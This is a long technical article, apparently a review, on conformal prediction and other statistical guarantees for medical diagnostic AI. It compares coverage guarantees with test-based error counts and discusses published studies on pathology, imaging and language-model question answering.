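Vovk's theorem shows that no method can guarantee this for every f, but a developer can require it for a chosen class of functions. If the class contains only the constant f = 1, the condition is marginal coverage. If the class contains, for each group, a function that equals 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, the condition is coverage within each group.

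In their method, the threshold varies with the patient's data. When the guarantee covers patient groups, the threshold is the sum of one amount for each group the patient belongs to, so the threshold for a woman of 80 is the amount for women plus the amount for people over 75. Quantile regression, which fits a chosen percentile instead of an average, sets these amounts. The method keeps an exact guarantee with a finite sample by repeating the fit for each new patient, with that patient's unknown score included.

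For a collection of groups 𝒢, coverage in each group G is at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + |𝒢| / ((n+1) · P(X ∈ G)).

With 10 groups, 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, coverage of a group that makes up 10% of patients is between 90% and 100%, so the sets may be much longer than necessary. With 10,000 cases, coverage is between 90% and 91%. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90% at any sample size.

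The functions can also represent distribution shifts. A function that equals 2 for patients over 75 and 1 for everyone else describes a hospital where the ratio of older patients to others is twice as high. The guarantee holds for every shift in the class at once, as long as patients with the same data have the same disease risks as before. For very flexible classes, exact coverage cannot be guaranteed, so Gibbs and colleagues estimate the method's actual coverage under a given shift.

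Developers still have to choose the class in advance. Hullman stresses this limit. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that the approach requires precise knowledge of which shifts to expect, and that the sets may be too large to use. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to groups defined by patient data and diagnosis together, such as women with melanoma. Its guarantee has a margin of error that shrinks as the calibration sample grows but is larger for rare groups.

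Rare groups were also hard to correct for in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of forecasts in Alzheimer's disease. The guarantee held on average because excess coverage of patients who were easy to predict offset low coverage of high-risk patients. The study attributes the low coverage to small size in some groups and extreme outcomes in others, so it pools small groups and calibrates separately where outcomes are extreme. This restored the target coverage for most high-risk groups, but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases. These included people with two copies of a risk gene and people with low scores on a standard cognitive test.

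### Limits on other kinds of error

Coverage treats every set as a success or a failure, which is too crude for some tasks. If a chest X-ray shows four findings, a list with three of them is better than an empty one. Software that outlines a polyp in a colonoscopy image will almost never mark every pixel correctly. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) replaces the failure count with a loss, such as the share of a patient's findings that the software missed. The list with three of the four findings has a loss of 0.25.

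The developers choose a setting λ, where a higher value means longer lists or larger outlines. If R̂(λ) is the average loss on n calibration cases and B is the largest possible loss, they take the smallest λ for which

n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The term B/(n+1) accounts for the worst possible loss on the new patient. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss for the new patient is at most α. When the loss is 1 for a set that omits the right diagnosis and 0 otherwise, the procedure is the same as split conformal prediction.

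The theorem requires that raising λ never increases the loss. Missed disease meets this condition, because adding findings to the list cannot cause more disease to be missed. The share of false alarms among the listed findings can rise or fall as the list grows, so it does not meet the condition. For such losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues show by example that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

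The method was tested on colonoscopy images pooled from several public datasets, with 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing. The target was to miss at most 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits, the software missed an average of 9.87%. This average could come from missing a thin edge of every polyp or from missing about one polyp in ten completely. Missing whole polyps would matter far more to a patient.

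The number of false positives under this guarantee still depends on the model. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) fine-tuned a polyp model with the guarantee built into its training. The share of missed pixels stayed at the target, while false positives fell by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the target.

Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026), in *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, found that the standard method did much worse on large polyps than on average. They used 400 images for calibration and 100 for testing, again with a target of 10%, and divided the polyps into three size groups. The standard method missed 8.3% overall but 24.9% in the worst group (their listed results give 24.9%, but their text gives 31.9%). Using separate settings for each group reduced the worst figure to 9.8%. A single setting that gave extra weight to rare, large polyps reduced it to 11.7%, slightly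 over the target, because that method controls only a weighted average of the groups.

The single setting may still be more practical. The groups depend on the polyp's true size, which the software doesn't know before it outlines the polyp. Separate settings also failed on street scenes, where some groups had little calibration data and the outlines averaged about 50 times the true area.

Conformal risk control limits an average over calibration samples, so one hospital's loss may exceed α. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, provide a guarantee for the system that a hospital actually uses. If R(λ̂) is the average loss over future patients at the chosen setting,

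P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The method chooses settings through a series of statistical tests. For each candidate setting, the null hypothesis is that the loss exceeds α. Developers use the calibration cases to compute a p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the hypothesis were true, and keep only settings for which it is low enough to reject the hypothesis. Because repeated testing raises the chance of keeping a setting whose loss exceeds α, they either apply a stricter standard to each test or test the settings in an order fixed in advance, usually starting with the most cautious, and stop at the first failure.

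Suppose a developer has 200 calibration patients with a disease and wants to miss at most 10% of such patients. Conformal risk control accepts a setting that misses up to 19 of the 200. But by the binomial distribution, about 47% of such calibrations would give a true miss rate above 10%. To reduce that share to 5%, the developer can use learn-then-test with an exact binomial test and a fixed order, which accepts a setting only if it misses 12 or fewer of the 200. The stricter rule gives longer lists and more false alarms.

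Learn-then-test also works for losses that rise and fall as a setting changes, and for several losses at once. A developer could limit missed disease and false alarms together, or limit the error rate among the cases on which the software acts. If no setting passes, the method returns none, which means the calibration data do not support the claim. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the simpler guarantee on expected loss to some of these losses, including the share of the area marked as polyp that is healthy tissue.

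### Guarantees for language models

A large language model produces text by computing probabilities for the next word or part of a word. A multiple-choice question has a finite list of answers, so ordinary conformal prediction applies. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), for example, medical models answered with a single option, and the researchers computed conformal scores from each model's values for all the options.

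*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) shows how little such a guarantee can be worth. The researchers tested two models, Qwen and Jais, on separate sets of medical questions in the two languages. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. At 90% coverage, the sets looked like this:

| Model and language | Average share of options listed | Questions with every option listed |
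|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 63% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 78% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 86% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 89% | 67% |

The Arabic sets from Jais contained almost 90% of the options, the share that random choice would need for 90% coverage. When Qwen returned a single answer, it was right for 86.7% of English questions and 78.1% of Arabic ones. A clinician who assumed that such answers were right 90% of the time would be overconfident, because the sets that listed every option had raised the average coverage.

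Free text has no list of options to compare with a threshold, and a model can word one diagnosis in thousands of ways. Researchers restore a guarantee by turning the answer into something they can mark as right or wrong.

Developers can sample several answers to the same question until a stopping rule is met, for instance when the answers' combined quality scores pass a level λ. They try different levels on calibration questions and use learn-then-test to choose one. The collection counts as correct if at least one answer in it is acceptable, so the others may be wrong. The model must also be able to produce an acceptable answer. If it produces none in 20 attempts for 15% of questions, no stopping rule limited to 20 attempts can achieve 90% coverage.

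Another method for free text is to divide an answer into separate claims and delete those with low confidence, measured for example by how often the claim recurs when the model answers again. Each calibration answer is scored by the highest confidence among its false claims, since the filter must delete everything up to that level to leave only true claims. The usual conformal threshold then ensures that at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) includes tests on long answers from Mistral 7B with a target of 80%, which would allow false claims in up to one in five filtered answers.

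Under this definition, an empty answer counts as correct, and so does one that omits a warning. Suppose a model writes that a patient with chest pain can take a nitrate, but not after taking sildenafil, an erectile dysfunction drug that can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure when combined with nitrates. If the filter removes the warning and keeps the recommendation, every remaining claim may be true in general, but the advice is unsafe for a patient who has taken sildenafil.

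The model can also abstain when its sampled answers disagree too much. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. Requiring more agreement never increases this loss, so conformal risk control can keep its expected value at or below 10%. This limits wrong answers as a share of all questions. A model that answers only 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong meets the limit, although half its answers are wrong. Learn-then-test can limit the error rate among the answers given, which a clinician reading one of them needs to know.

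All three guarantees depend on how the developers judged the calibration answers. If another language model judged them and wrongly approved an answer for 5% of questions, a guarantee that 90% of collections contain an approved answer would ensure only that 85% contain a truly acceptable one.

Ashby and colleagues reviewed 106 studies of conformal methods for language models in August 2026. According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education website, many of the earlier studies used only multiple-choice medical exams, which do not resemble real consultations. On free-text tasks, scores based on repeated sampling gave smaller sets and coverage closer to the target than scores based on the model's word probabilities. Standard conformal methods assume exchangeability, so they are not robust when patient populations differ, although Omnicuris claims that conformal methods are.

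## What a test run proves, and how a guarantee differs from it

All of these guarantees require a sample of labelled cases. A developer could instead run the finished system on the same cases and count its errors, as researchers usually do with a new diagnostic test. What the count proves depends on how many cases there are and how the developer obtained them.

### The margin around a count

Suppose that n patients are independent draws from the population in which a hospital will use a fixed system, and that the system errs on a share p of that population. The number of errors X in the test then follows the binomial distribution:

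P(X = x) = n! / (x! (n − x)!) · pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ.

The developer observes the count X and wants to know the true coverage p. An exact confidence interval contains every value of p that would not make the observed count surprisingly high or low. In the earlier example, where the test found the right diagnosis in 912 of 1,000 prediction sets, the 95% interval for true coverage runs from about 89% to 93%. The 95% describes the procedure. If many developers each drew their own sample and computed an interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

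A developer may only want to show that coverage is at least 90%. At 95% confidence, this takes at least 916 correct sets out of 1,000, so 912 is not enough. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many.

The formula is simplest when the system makes no errors in n cases, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this probability equal to 0.05 and solve for p, which gives an upper 95% limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 cases, the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

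| Cases tested, with no misses | Exact upper 95% limit on the miss rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

A single miss in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%, and a developer who expects one miss needs 473 cases to keep the limit under 1%. Carter and Woolson repeat an older warning that a diagnostic test with no false negatives in a small sample invites unreasonable optimism. The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in drug safety and notes that it can suggest an unobserved side effect is more common than it is.

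For missed disease, n counts only patients who have it. Radiologists in the German screening programme found about six cancers per 1,000 women, so a test with 300 cancers would need about 50,000 women. A developer who wants the same limit for both women under 60 and older women needs 300 cancers in each group.

### Failure rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 used similar arithmetic to argue that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Both were about software for tasks such as controlling an aircraft, where a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average. Running 10,000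 copies until one failed would take 114 years on average, and a single failure would still be too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a test without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the software runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

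t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours. An observer who needs an even chance of a million hours without failure but tests for only 1,000 must already believe, before the test starts, that the system is that reliable.

Repairing faults during the test does not help enough, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running time. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from how an experimental program improved as programmers removed its bugs. They calculated that meeting the aircraft requirement would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

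Some of this does not apply to diagnosis. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive an input in use but can process test inputs quickly. If a system received one input a day in use and took a tenth of a second to process each test input, testing it to their aircraft requirement would take only 1.3 years. Diagnostic software is similar, since it can read stored X-rays much faster than new patients arrive. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must also decide whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than running the program. This is the main obstacle in diagnosis, because a computer can read a million X-rays in a test, but counting its errors requires an established diagnosis for each one.

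Medicine also rarely needs such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini note that human surgery is already quite prone to failure, so a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the risk. The same is true of reading mammograms. In the British test of Google's system, the first human reader had a sensitivity of 0.437, which means missing more than half of the cancers. A useful claim about software could therefore concern miss rates of tens of percent, which a test with a few hundred cancers can establish. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who had attributed a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The lowest failure rate a test can support depends on the confidence required and how much testing someone can pay for.

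A coverage guarantee has the same limit. For 99.9% coverage, conformal prediction needs at least 999 calibration cases. It needs 2,995 for the guarantee to hold with 95% confidence for the hospital's own fixed system. A test also needs 2,995 cases, with no misses, to support that claim. Supporting an error rate of one in a billion would take at least a billion labelled patients with either method.

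### How a count can mislead

The binomial interval accounts only for chance in the draw of cases. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the same 200 cases and reports the best result, the interval around it is wrong. If every version has a true error rate of 10% and their errors are independent, the best version will make about 12 errors on average, for an apparent error rate of 6%. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same patients, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

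Tuning a threshold on the test sample causes a similar error. Suppose a developer lowers the threshold until the software flags all 20 patients in the sample who have the disease, then reports a sensitivity of 100%. By the counting argument behind conformal prediction, the next patient with the disease has one chance in 21 of scoring lower than all 20, so sensitivity on new patients will average about 95%. Conformal prediction also tunes a threshold on labelled cases, but the n+1 in its formula corrects for the error.

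In a test with leakage, the model has information that it will lack in clinical use. If one X-ray of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model may recognise the patient instead of the disease. Leakage can also occur when X-rays were taken after diagnosis. If many X-rays of pleural effusion show the tube that doctors inserted to drain it, a model can score well by detecting tubes, but it will miss patients who have not yet been treated.

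A large number of cases can make a test result look more precise than it is. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* uses a collection of tissue images with 50 annotated slides from five clinics. The researchers cut the slides into small squares, and their validation set alone contains 126,672 of them. If each square came from a different patient, the margin of error on an accuracy of 97.6% would be less than a tenth of a percentage point. But squares from the same slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner, so the real margin for new patients is far wider.

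Test sites may also differ from the hospitals that will use the product. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used, and in 1993 they knew of no way to predict it for one environment from tests in another. In the tissue study, the prediction sets reached their target coverage on images from the three clinics that had supplied the training data, but not on images from the other two.

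A coverage guarantee does not protect against any of these errors. If the calibration films show drainage tubes, the model gives the true diagnosis a high probability in most of them, so the threshold will be too strict for patients without tubes. Calibrating on thousands of squares from a few slides gives a guarantee only for further squares from those slides.

### The same sample used in two ways

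Tests and guarantees share these weaknesses because they depend on the same assumption about sampling. The binomial interval requires test cases drawn independently from the population of future patients. The averaged coverage theorem needs only exchangeability, which is slightly weaker, but the guarantee for one fixed calibration also needs independent draws.

The chance error is also about the same size. If a system's true coverage is 90%, the coverage that developers measure on 1,000 test cases has a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. If they instead use 1,000 cases to calibrate a system for 90% coverage, its true coverage varies by chance, with about the same standard deviation.

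The figures below are for continuous scores without ties:

| | Calibrating on n cases | Testing on n cases |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer does | Sets the threshold | Leaves the system alone and counts errors |
| Showing 90% coverage with 95% confidence, n = 1,000 | Use the 916th smallest score as the threshold | Find at least 916 correct sets |
| Smallest n for that claim | 29 | 29, with no misses |
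| Smallest n for 99.9% coverage with 95% confidence | 2,995 | 2,995, with no misses |
| If the model is poor | The sets get longer | The system fails the test |

Calibration makes better use of scarce labels because, under the theorem, the same cases can set the threshold and support the coverage claim. A hospital with 200 labelled cases can calibrate on all of them for a target of 90% and claim coverage of about 86% with 95% confidence. If it instead sets the threshold on 100 cases and finds 90 correct sets when testing on the other 100, it can claim only about 84%. Calibrating on all 200 gains about two percentage points, but the hospital gives up an independent check that could expose a programming error.

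### Four arguments for a guarantee

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend conformal prediction because its guarantee holds for any trained model, with a finite sample and at an error rate the user chooses. Another argument for it is that developers can renew the guarantee after each model update. Even *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, which is mostly critical, describes guarantees as essential in high-risk fields such as medicine.

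The guarantee and a binomial interval both hold for any model. Butler and Finelli treat software in a test as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs, so their arithmetic is the same for a neural network as for a flight controller. The test is also more informative about the model. A model with random scores can still reach its target coverage, but counting its correct leading diagnoses would reveal the problem within a few dozen cases.

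The argument from finite samples applies to methods that are only approximately right for large n, such as the usual estimate plus or minus two standard errors, but not to the exact binomial interval, which is valid for any n. With 10 cases, testing and calibration both give valid but weak results. A test with 10 correct answers out of 10 supports a claim of only 74% coverage with 95% confidence, and calibration on 10 cases supports the same claim.

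Calibration has the advantage that the error rate is chosen in advance. A test may show that a system misses 17% of cases when the hospital can accept only 10%, and the developer then has to improve the system and find new test cases. Calibration adjusts the output until it meets the target, but this makes the sets of possible diagnoses longer. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* gives an example with two possible diagnoses and 90% coverage. One system might return a correct single diagnosis for 80% of patients, both diagnoses for 10% and a wrong single diagnosis for 10%. Another might return both diagnoses for 90% of patients and a wrong single diagnosis for the rest. Both systems have the same coverage, but the second is wrong whenever it returns only one diagnosis.

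Renewal after an update matters because a good record does not transfer to a new version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit to the harm. They also calculate that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a development method that has succeeded n times out of n will succeed the next time with probability (n+1)/(n+2). After eight good versions, there is still a one-in-ten chance that the ninth is bad.

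Developers can recalibrate the new version on the old calibration cases, provided that they did not use those cases to train or select it. They can also reuse an old test sample on the same condition, so neither method needs new labels here. If the new version is worse, a test shows the decline and the developer has to deal with it, whereas recalibration restores coverage by lengthening the prediction sets. Someone then has to monitor the length of the sets, which requires no labels. When the hospital or the scanner changes, recalibration needs new labelled cases. In the tissue study, 1,000 images from the two new clinics restored coverage, but the researchers think this could be a heavy burden if every site has to do it. They also mention a debate about whether such data would be better used to improve the model.

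### A predictor that ignores the patient

Software can reach exactly 90% coverage for every individual patient and still have no clinical use. For example, it could list all diagnoses for a random 90% of patients and none for the rest, without using the X-ray.

Its coverage is also 90% for every disease and every group of patients, which is hard to achieve in real systems. It needs no calibration cases, and a change of scanner or population can't affect its coverage. So even the most demanding kind of coverage doesn't show that a system is useful unless the developers also report the size of its sets.

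A test that counts only coverage has the same problem as the theorem. If developers ran the trivial predictor on 1,000 labelled cases, they would find the right diagnosis in about 900 of its lists. To detect the problem, they would have to measure something else, such as the number of diagnoses per list or how often the software narrows the choice correctly. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the uncertain value of prediction sets to the unclear relationship between coverage and decision makers' goals.

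### Claims that need a theorem and claims that need a test

A theorem can support claims about systems and hospitals that nobody has tested. Before any of its customers has labelled a case, a manufacturer can state that average coverage across them will be at least 90% if each calibrates on patients exchangeable with its future patients. The statement also applies to versions of the model that do not exist yet. Past tests could not establish this, however many there were, because each test concerns one version and one population.

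Such a claim is weak because it depends on a condition that may not hold. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which the real product may not match. They suggest estimating the probability that an assumption holds and, to be cautious, counting every case where it doesn't as a failure. If a hospital is 95% sure that its patients are exchangeable with the calibration cases, a 90% guarantee falls to 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The 95% is hard to justify. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties of software turned out to be false.

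Only observation can show how accurate the model is, how many diagnoses its sets contain and how clinicians perform with it. A test can also expose a false assumption behind the guarantee. Suppose a hospital runs a system with a 90% guarantee on 100 of its own labelled patients. If 16 or more of the sets omit the right diagnosis, the hospital can reject the claim of 90% coverage, with at most a 5% risk of doing so wrongly. This test has an 87% chance of detecting a fall in true coverage to 80%, but only about a 14% chance of detecting a fall to 88%, so passing it does not prove that the patients are exchangeable.

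## Studies on stored medical data: coverage reached and size of the sets

In a retrospective study, researchers run a system on stored records with known diagnoses, and no patient's care depends on the output. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022) reviewed 14 clinical papers on conformal prediction found in an April 2021 search. One of these papers used the records of 6,387 patients with severe abdominal pain to choose among nine possible causes. It calculated how likely the system was to confuse each pair of conditions but did not report whether this helped anyone in a hospital. According to Vazquez and Facelli, most teams had worked in isolation, with little or no input from practising clinicians, and the teams' data differed so much that nobody could say which method was best.

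That review left out image analysis, the subject of many later studies. The literature has also spread to other fields. Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, surveyed possible uses in genomics alone, and a review by Ashby and colleagues in August 2026 covered 106 studies of language models. Clinicians took part in several of the studies described below, but only to label images or check unusual cases, and no clinician used a prediction set to make a decision.

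### Results from six studies

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, classified prostate biopsies as benign or cancerous. Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz (2022), in *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging*, graded the narrowing of the spinal canal on MRI scans of the lower back. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, distinguished two subtypes of lung cancer on microscope slides. Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, classified skin lesions in different groups of patients. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*,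 studied cells from cervical smears. The table also includes the coronary disease study by Lin and colleagues.

| Study and task | Cases | Target coverage | Coverage reached | Average set size | Singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues: prostate cancer or benign | 794 biopsies from 123 men | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.22 of 2 | 78% |
| Lu and colleagues: spinal narrowing, four grades | 6,093 gradings from 409 patients | 90% | 90.1% | 1.28 of 4 | Not stated; most sets hold 1 or 2 grades |
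| Zhang and colleagues: two lung cancer subtypes | 89 patients | 95% | About 96% | About 1.17 of 2 | About 83% |
| Lin and colleagues: coronary disease or none | 60 patients | 90% | 96.7% | 1.32 of 2 | 68% |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues: eight types of skin lesion | 4,654 images | 80% | Close to 80%, from a chart | Not stated | Not stated; most sets hold 1 or 2 types |
| Hagos and colleagues: cervical cells, four categories | 438 image tiles from 25 smears | 95% | 89% to 98%, depending on method and model | 1.60 to 2.47 of 4 | Not stated |

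The average set sizes for the prostate and lung studies can be calculated from the published counts, because with two possible labels and no empty sets, each set holds either one label or both.

Coverage near the target is expected when researchers split one collection at random, because random splitting makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable. Set size varies much more and indicates whether the output is useful. Lu and colleagues compared three methods at a target of 90%. All three reached the target, but the sets contained an average of 1.28 of the four grades with two methods and 3.44 with the third.

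One of the two better methods builds sets only from consecutive grades, so a set can be "mild or moderate" but not "none or severe". It starts with the most probable grade and keeps adding the more probable neighbouring grade until the set reaches the calibrated threshold.

Coverage averaged 90.1% but differed along the spine. It was 98.6% at the highest disc level, where narrowing was rare, and 83.2% between the fourth and fifth lumbar vertebrae, where average severity was greatest. Coverage also varied between random splits, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Each split used 5% of patients for calibration, or about 20 people with 305 gradings. If those gradings were independent, the Beta distribution would give a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. The observed spread is what about 120 independent gradings would give, probably because gradings from the same patient tend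 to be similar.

Long sets can also flag unusual scans. Lu and colleagues examined the reports of the 70 patients with the longest average sets and found 17 with a significant anomaly, such as metal implants, blurring from movement or a large tumour. A random sample of 70 patients included five such patients. Most of the flagged patients had no such anomaly, so a long set was only a weak sign of one.

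### The price of fewer errors

When there are only two possible diagnoses, a prediction set that contains both is a deferral. Without prediction sets, the prostate system made 14 errors on 794 biopsies. With them, it made one error and left 175 biopsies for a pathologist, or about 13 for each error avoided. In the coronary study, the model alone was wrong for nine of 60 patients. With prediction sets, it gave two wrong single answers and left 19 patients undecided. The lung system reduced errors from 14 to fewer than four and left about 15 patients undecided. That is fewer undecided patients per error avoided than in the other two studies, but part of the gain came from improvements to the model itself.

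In the prostate study, Olsson and colleagues set a target of 99.9% but had 837 calibration biopsies, fewer than the 999 that the standard procedure needs for this target. With fewer, that procedure would have listed both answers every time, so they must have used a variant. Their test result, one error in 794 biopsies, is also less precise than it appears. Even if the biopsies were independent, the result would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, six times the chosen rate, and they are not independent because they came from 123 men.

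In the lung study, Zhang and colleagues calibrated on only 100 patients. With a target as strict as 99% coverage, the threshold is then the highest of the 100 scores, so a single unusual patient determines how often the software defers. By their figures, a simpler version of the system gave a single correct answer for only about a third of the test patients at this target.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared set sizes between groups of patients. Most sets held one or two labels in ISIC 2019, a public collection mainly from white patients, but several in ASAN, a collection from Asian patients. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of ethnicity, because ASAN has 12 types of lesion and ISIC has eight, and each collection had its own model. In ISIC, the correct label was among the two most probable in the set for 80% to 100% of images in each lesion type, for both sexes and all age bands,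 so coverage in those groups was at least 80%. In ASAN, the range was about 70% to 90%, so coverage may have been below 80% for some lesion types.

The overall coverage figures are surprisingly good, with a reported maximum calibration error of 0.04 percentage points for ASAN. If this is the gap between target and observed coverage, it amounts to less than one of the 1,274 test images. With 985 calibration images, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the figure may have been calculated on the same images used to set the threshold.

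### Why sets grow and how to shorten them

The hardest cases determine the size of the sets. To reach 99% coverage, the threshold must admit the correct label in about 99 of every 100 calibration cases, including some where the model assigns that label a very low probability. The same threshold then admits many wrong labels for other patients, and their number grows with the number of possible labels. MIT EECS gives the example of software that lists 200 of 10,000 animal species to provide a strong guarantee.

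Shanmugam and colleagues shortened such lists with test-time augmentation, a technique in which a model examines several altered copies of an image. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They set aside 20% of the labelled cases available for calibration.
2. They make altered copies of each image, for example by shifting it or changing its contrast, and run the existing model on every copy.
3. They use the cases from step 1 to learn how much weight to give each kind of copy, choosing the weights that make the combined prediction most accurate.
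4. They combine the scores with these weights and compute the conformal threshold from the remaining 80% of cases.

The coverage guarantee survives because the researchers keep the cases used to learn the weights out of calibration, as they do with training cases.

On photographs in 1,000 categories, these steps shortened the average list by 17% at 99% coverage (to 31 labels), 13% at 95% and 9% at 90%. The technique moves the correct label up the model's ranking, for instance from 200th to 100th place. This does not change the top answer, but fewer wrong labels then pass the threshold.

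MIT EECS reports reductions in set size of 10% to 30% and presents the work as a way to help with medical diagnosis. Shanmugam and colleagues report average reductions of 10% to 14%, and they tested the method on images of everyday scenes, plant and animal species, and birds, but not on medical images. Some alterations might be unsuitable for medicine. For example, mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the other side of the chest, which is itself a rare abnormality. The learned weights can exclude unhelpful alterations, as they did with blurring, but a hospital would need enough labelled cases to learn those weights. Each extra copy of an image also requires another run of the model.

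### Coverage when experts disagree

All these figures depend on someone having decided which label is correct. Hagos and colleagues examined what happens when experts disagree. They used small image tiles from the cervical smears of 294 women at a hospital in rural Kenya. Six experts, each with at least 16 years of experience, took part in labelling the tiles. The researchers grouped the labels into four categories: normal, low-grade change, high-grade change and artefact (a flaw in the image or smear).

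Four of the experts had labelled all 438 test tiles. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For the usual coverage figure, the researchers took the majority label as correct. They then compared each prediction set with all the labels that the four experts had given. These are the results for one of their three neural networks, ResNet-18, with a target of 95%:

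| Conformal method | Coverage of majority label | Average set size | Share of listed categories that an expert chose | Share of experts' categories that the set listed | Sets identical to the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple score | 92% | 1.69 | 80% | 70% | 34% |
| Cumulative score | 96% | 2.08 | 72% | 76% | 29% |
| Cumulative score with a penalty for long sets | 98% | 2.21 | 69% | 78% | 27% |

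With the cumulative score, coverage was above its target, but on average 28% of the categories in a set had no votes from the four experts. The sets also left out 24% of the categories that experts had chosen. Across all methods, networks and targets, about a third of the sets matched the experts' labels exactly.

The simple score missed the 95% target with all three networks. One likely reason is that the test tiles came from a separate group of smears and were not exchangeable with the calibration tiles. High-grade changes made up 8.9% of the test tiles but 3.6% of the calibration tiles. The cumulative method was less affected, probably because it adds categories until their total probability reaches the threshold, and so includes one more category than the theorem requires.

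The size of a set reflected disagreement among the experts better than its contents did. At the 95% target, the number of categories in the set equalled the number of different expert labels for 58% to 93% of tiles, depending on the method and network. A large set may therefore indicate to a clinician that a tile is ambiguous without containing the right alternatives.

Hagos and colleagues conclude that coverage overstates performance and that the extra categories could mislead users. The first conclusion is well supported. The second is less certain, because four votes are too few to show that a category is implausible. If 10% of all cytologists would choose a category, there is a 66% chance that none of four would. Each expert also gave only one label per tile and may have considered others. The missing categories are a more serious problem, because an experienced cytologist had chosen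 them.

The coverage theorem cannot show who is right. Its Y is whatever label the developers assign to the calibration cases, so the meaning of the guarantee depends on where that label comes from. If Y is the majority vote, the guarantee applies to the label most of the panel would choose. If Y is the label of one randomly chosen expert, it applies to individual votes, which can require larger sets even from a perfect model.

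Suppose that experts agree completely on 70% of tiles and split 60 to 40 between two categories on the rest. A perfect model could cover the majority label every time with single-category sets, but those sets would cover only 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 88% of individual votes. To cover 90% of votes, the model would have to list both categories for at least 5% of all tiles.

Olsson and colleagues had already compared the sets with individual votes, using 87 prostate biopsies that 23 specialist pathologists had graded independently on a five-grade scale. At a target of 67%, the sets covered 65% of the pathologists' votes, and at 80% they covered 83%. The theorem did not guarantee this close match, because only one pathologist had graded the calibration cases. The result is more encouraging than the one for cervical cells, but it measures only whether votes fall inside the sets and does not count grades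 that no pathologist chose.

Choosing which cases to keep can also hide disagreement. Hagos and colleagues started with 7,119 tiles and dropped 1,206, or 17%, because no two experts agreed on a label. A laboratory cannot remove such tiles in advance, so coverage in practice could be lower. They also merged the standard categories for uncertain findings, which cytologists use to record that they cannot tell, into low-grade and high-grade change, so the prediction sets had no equivalent label.

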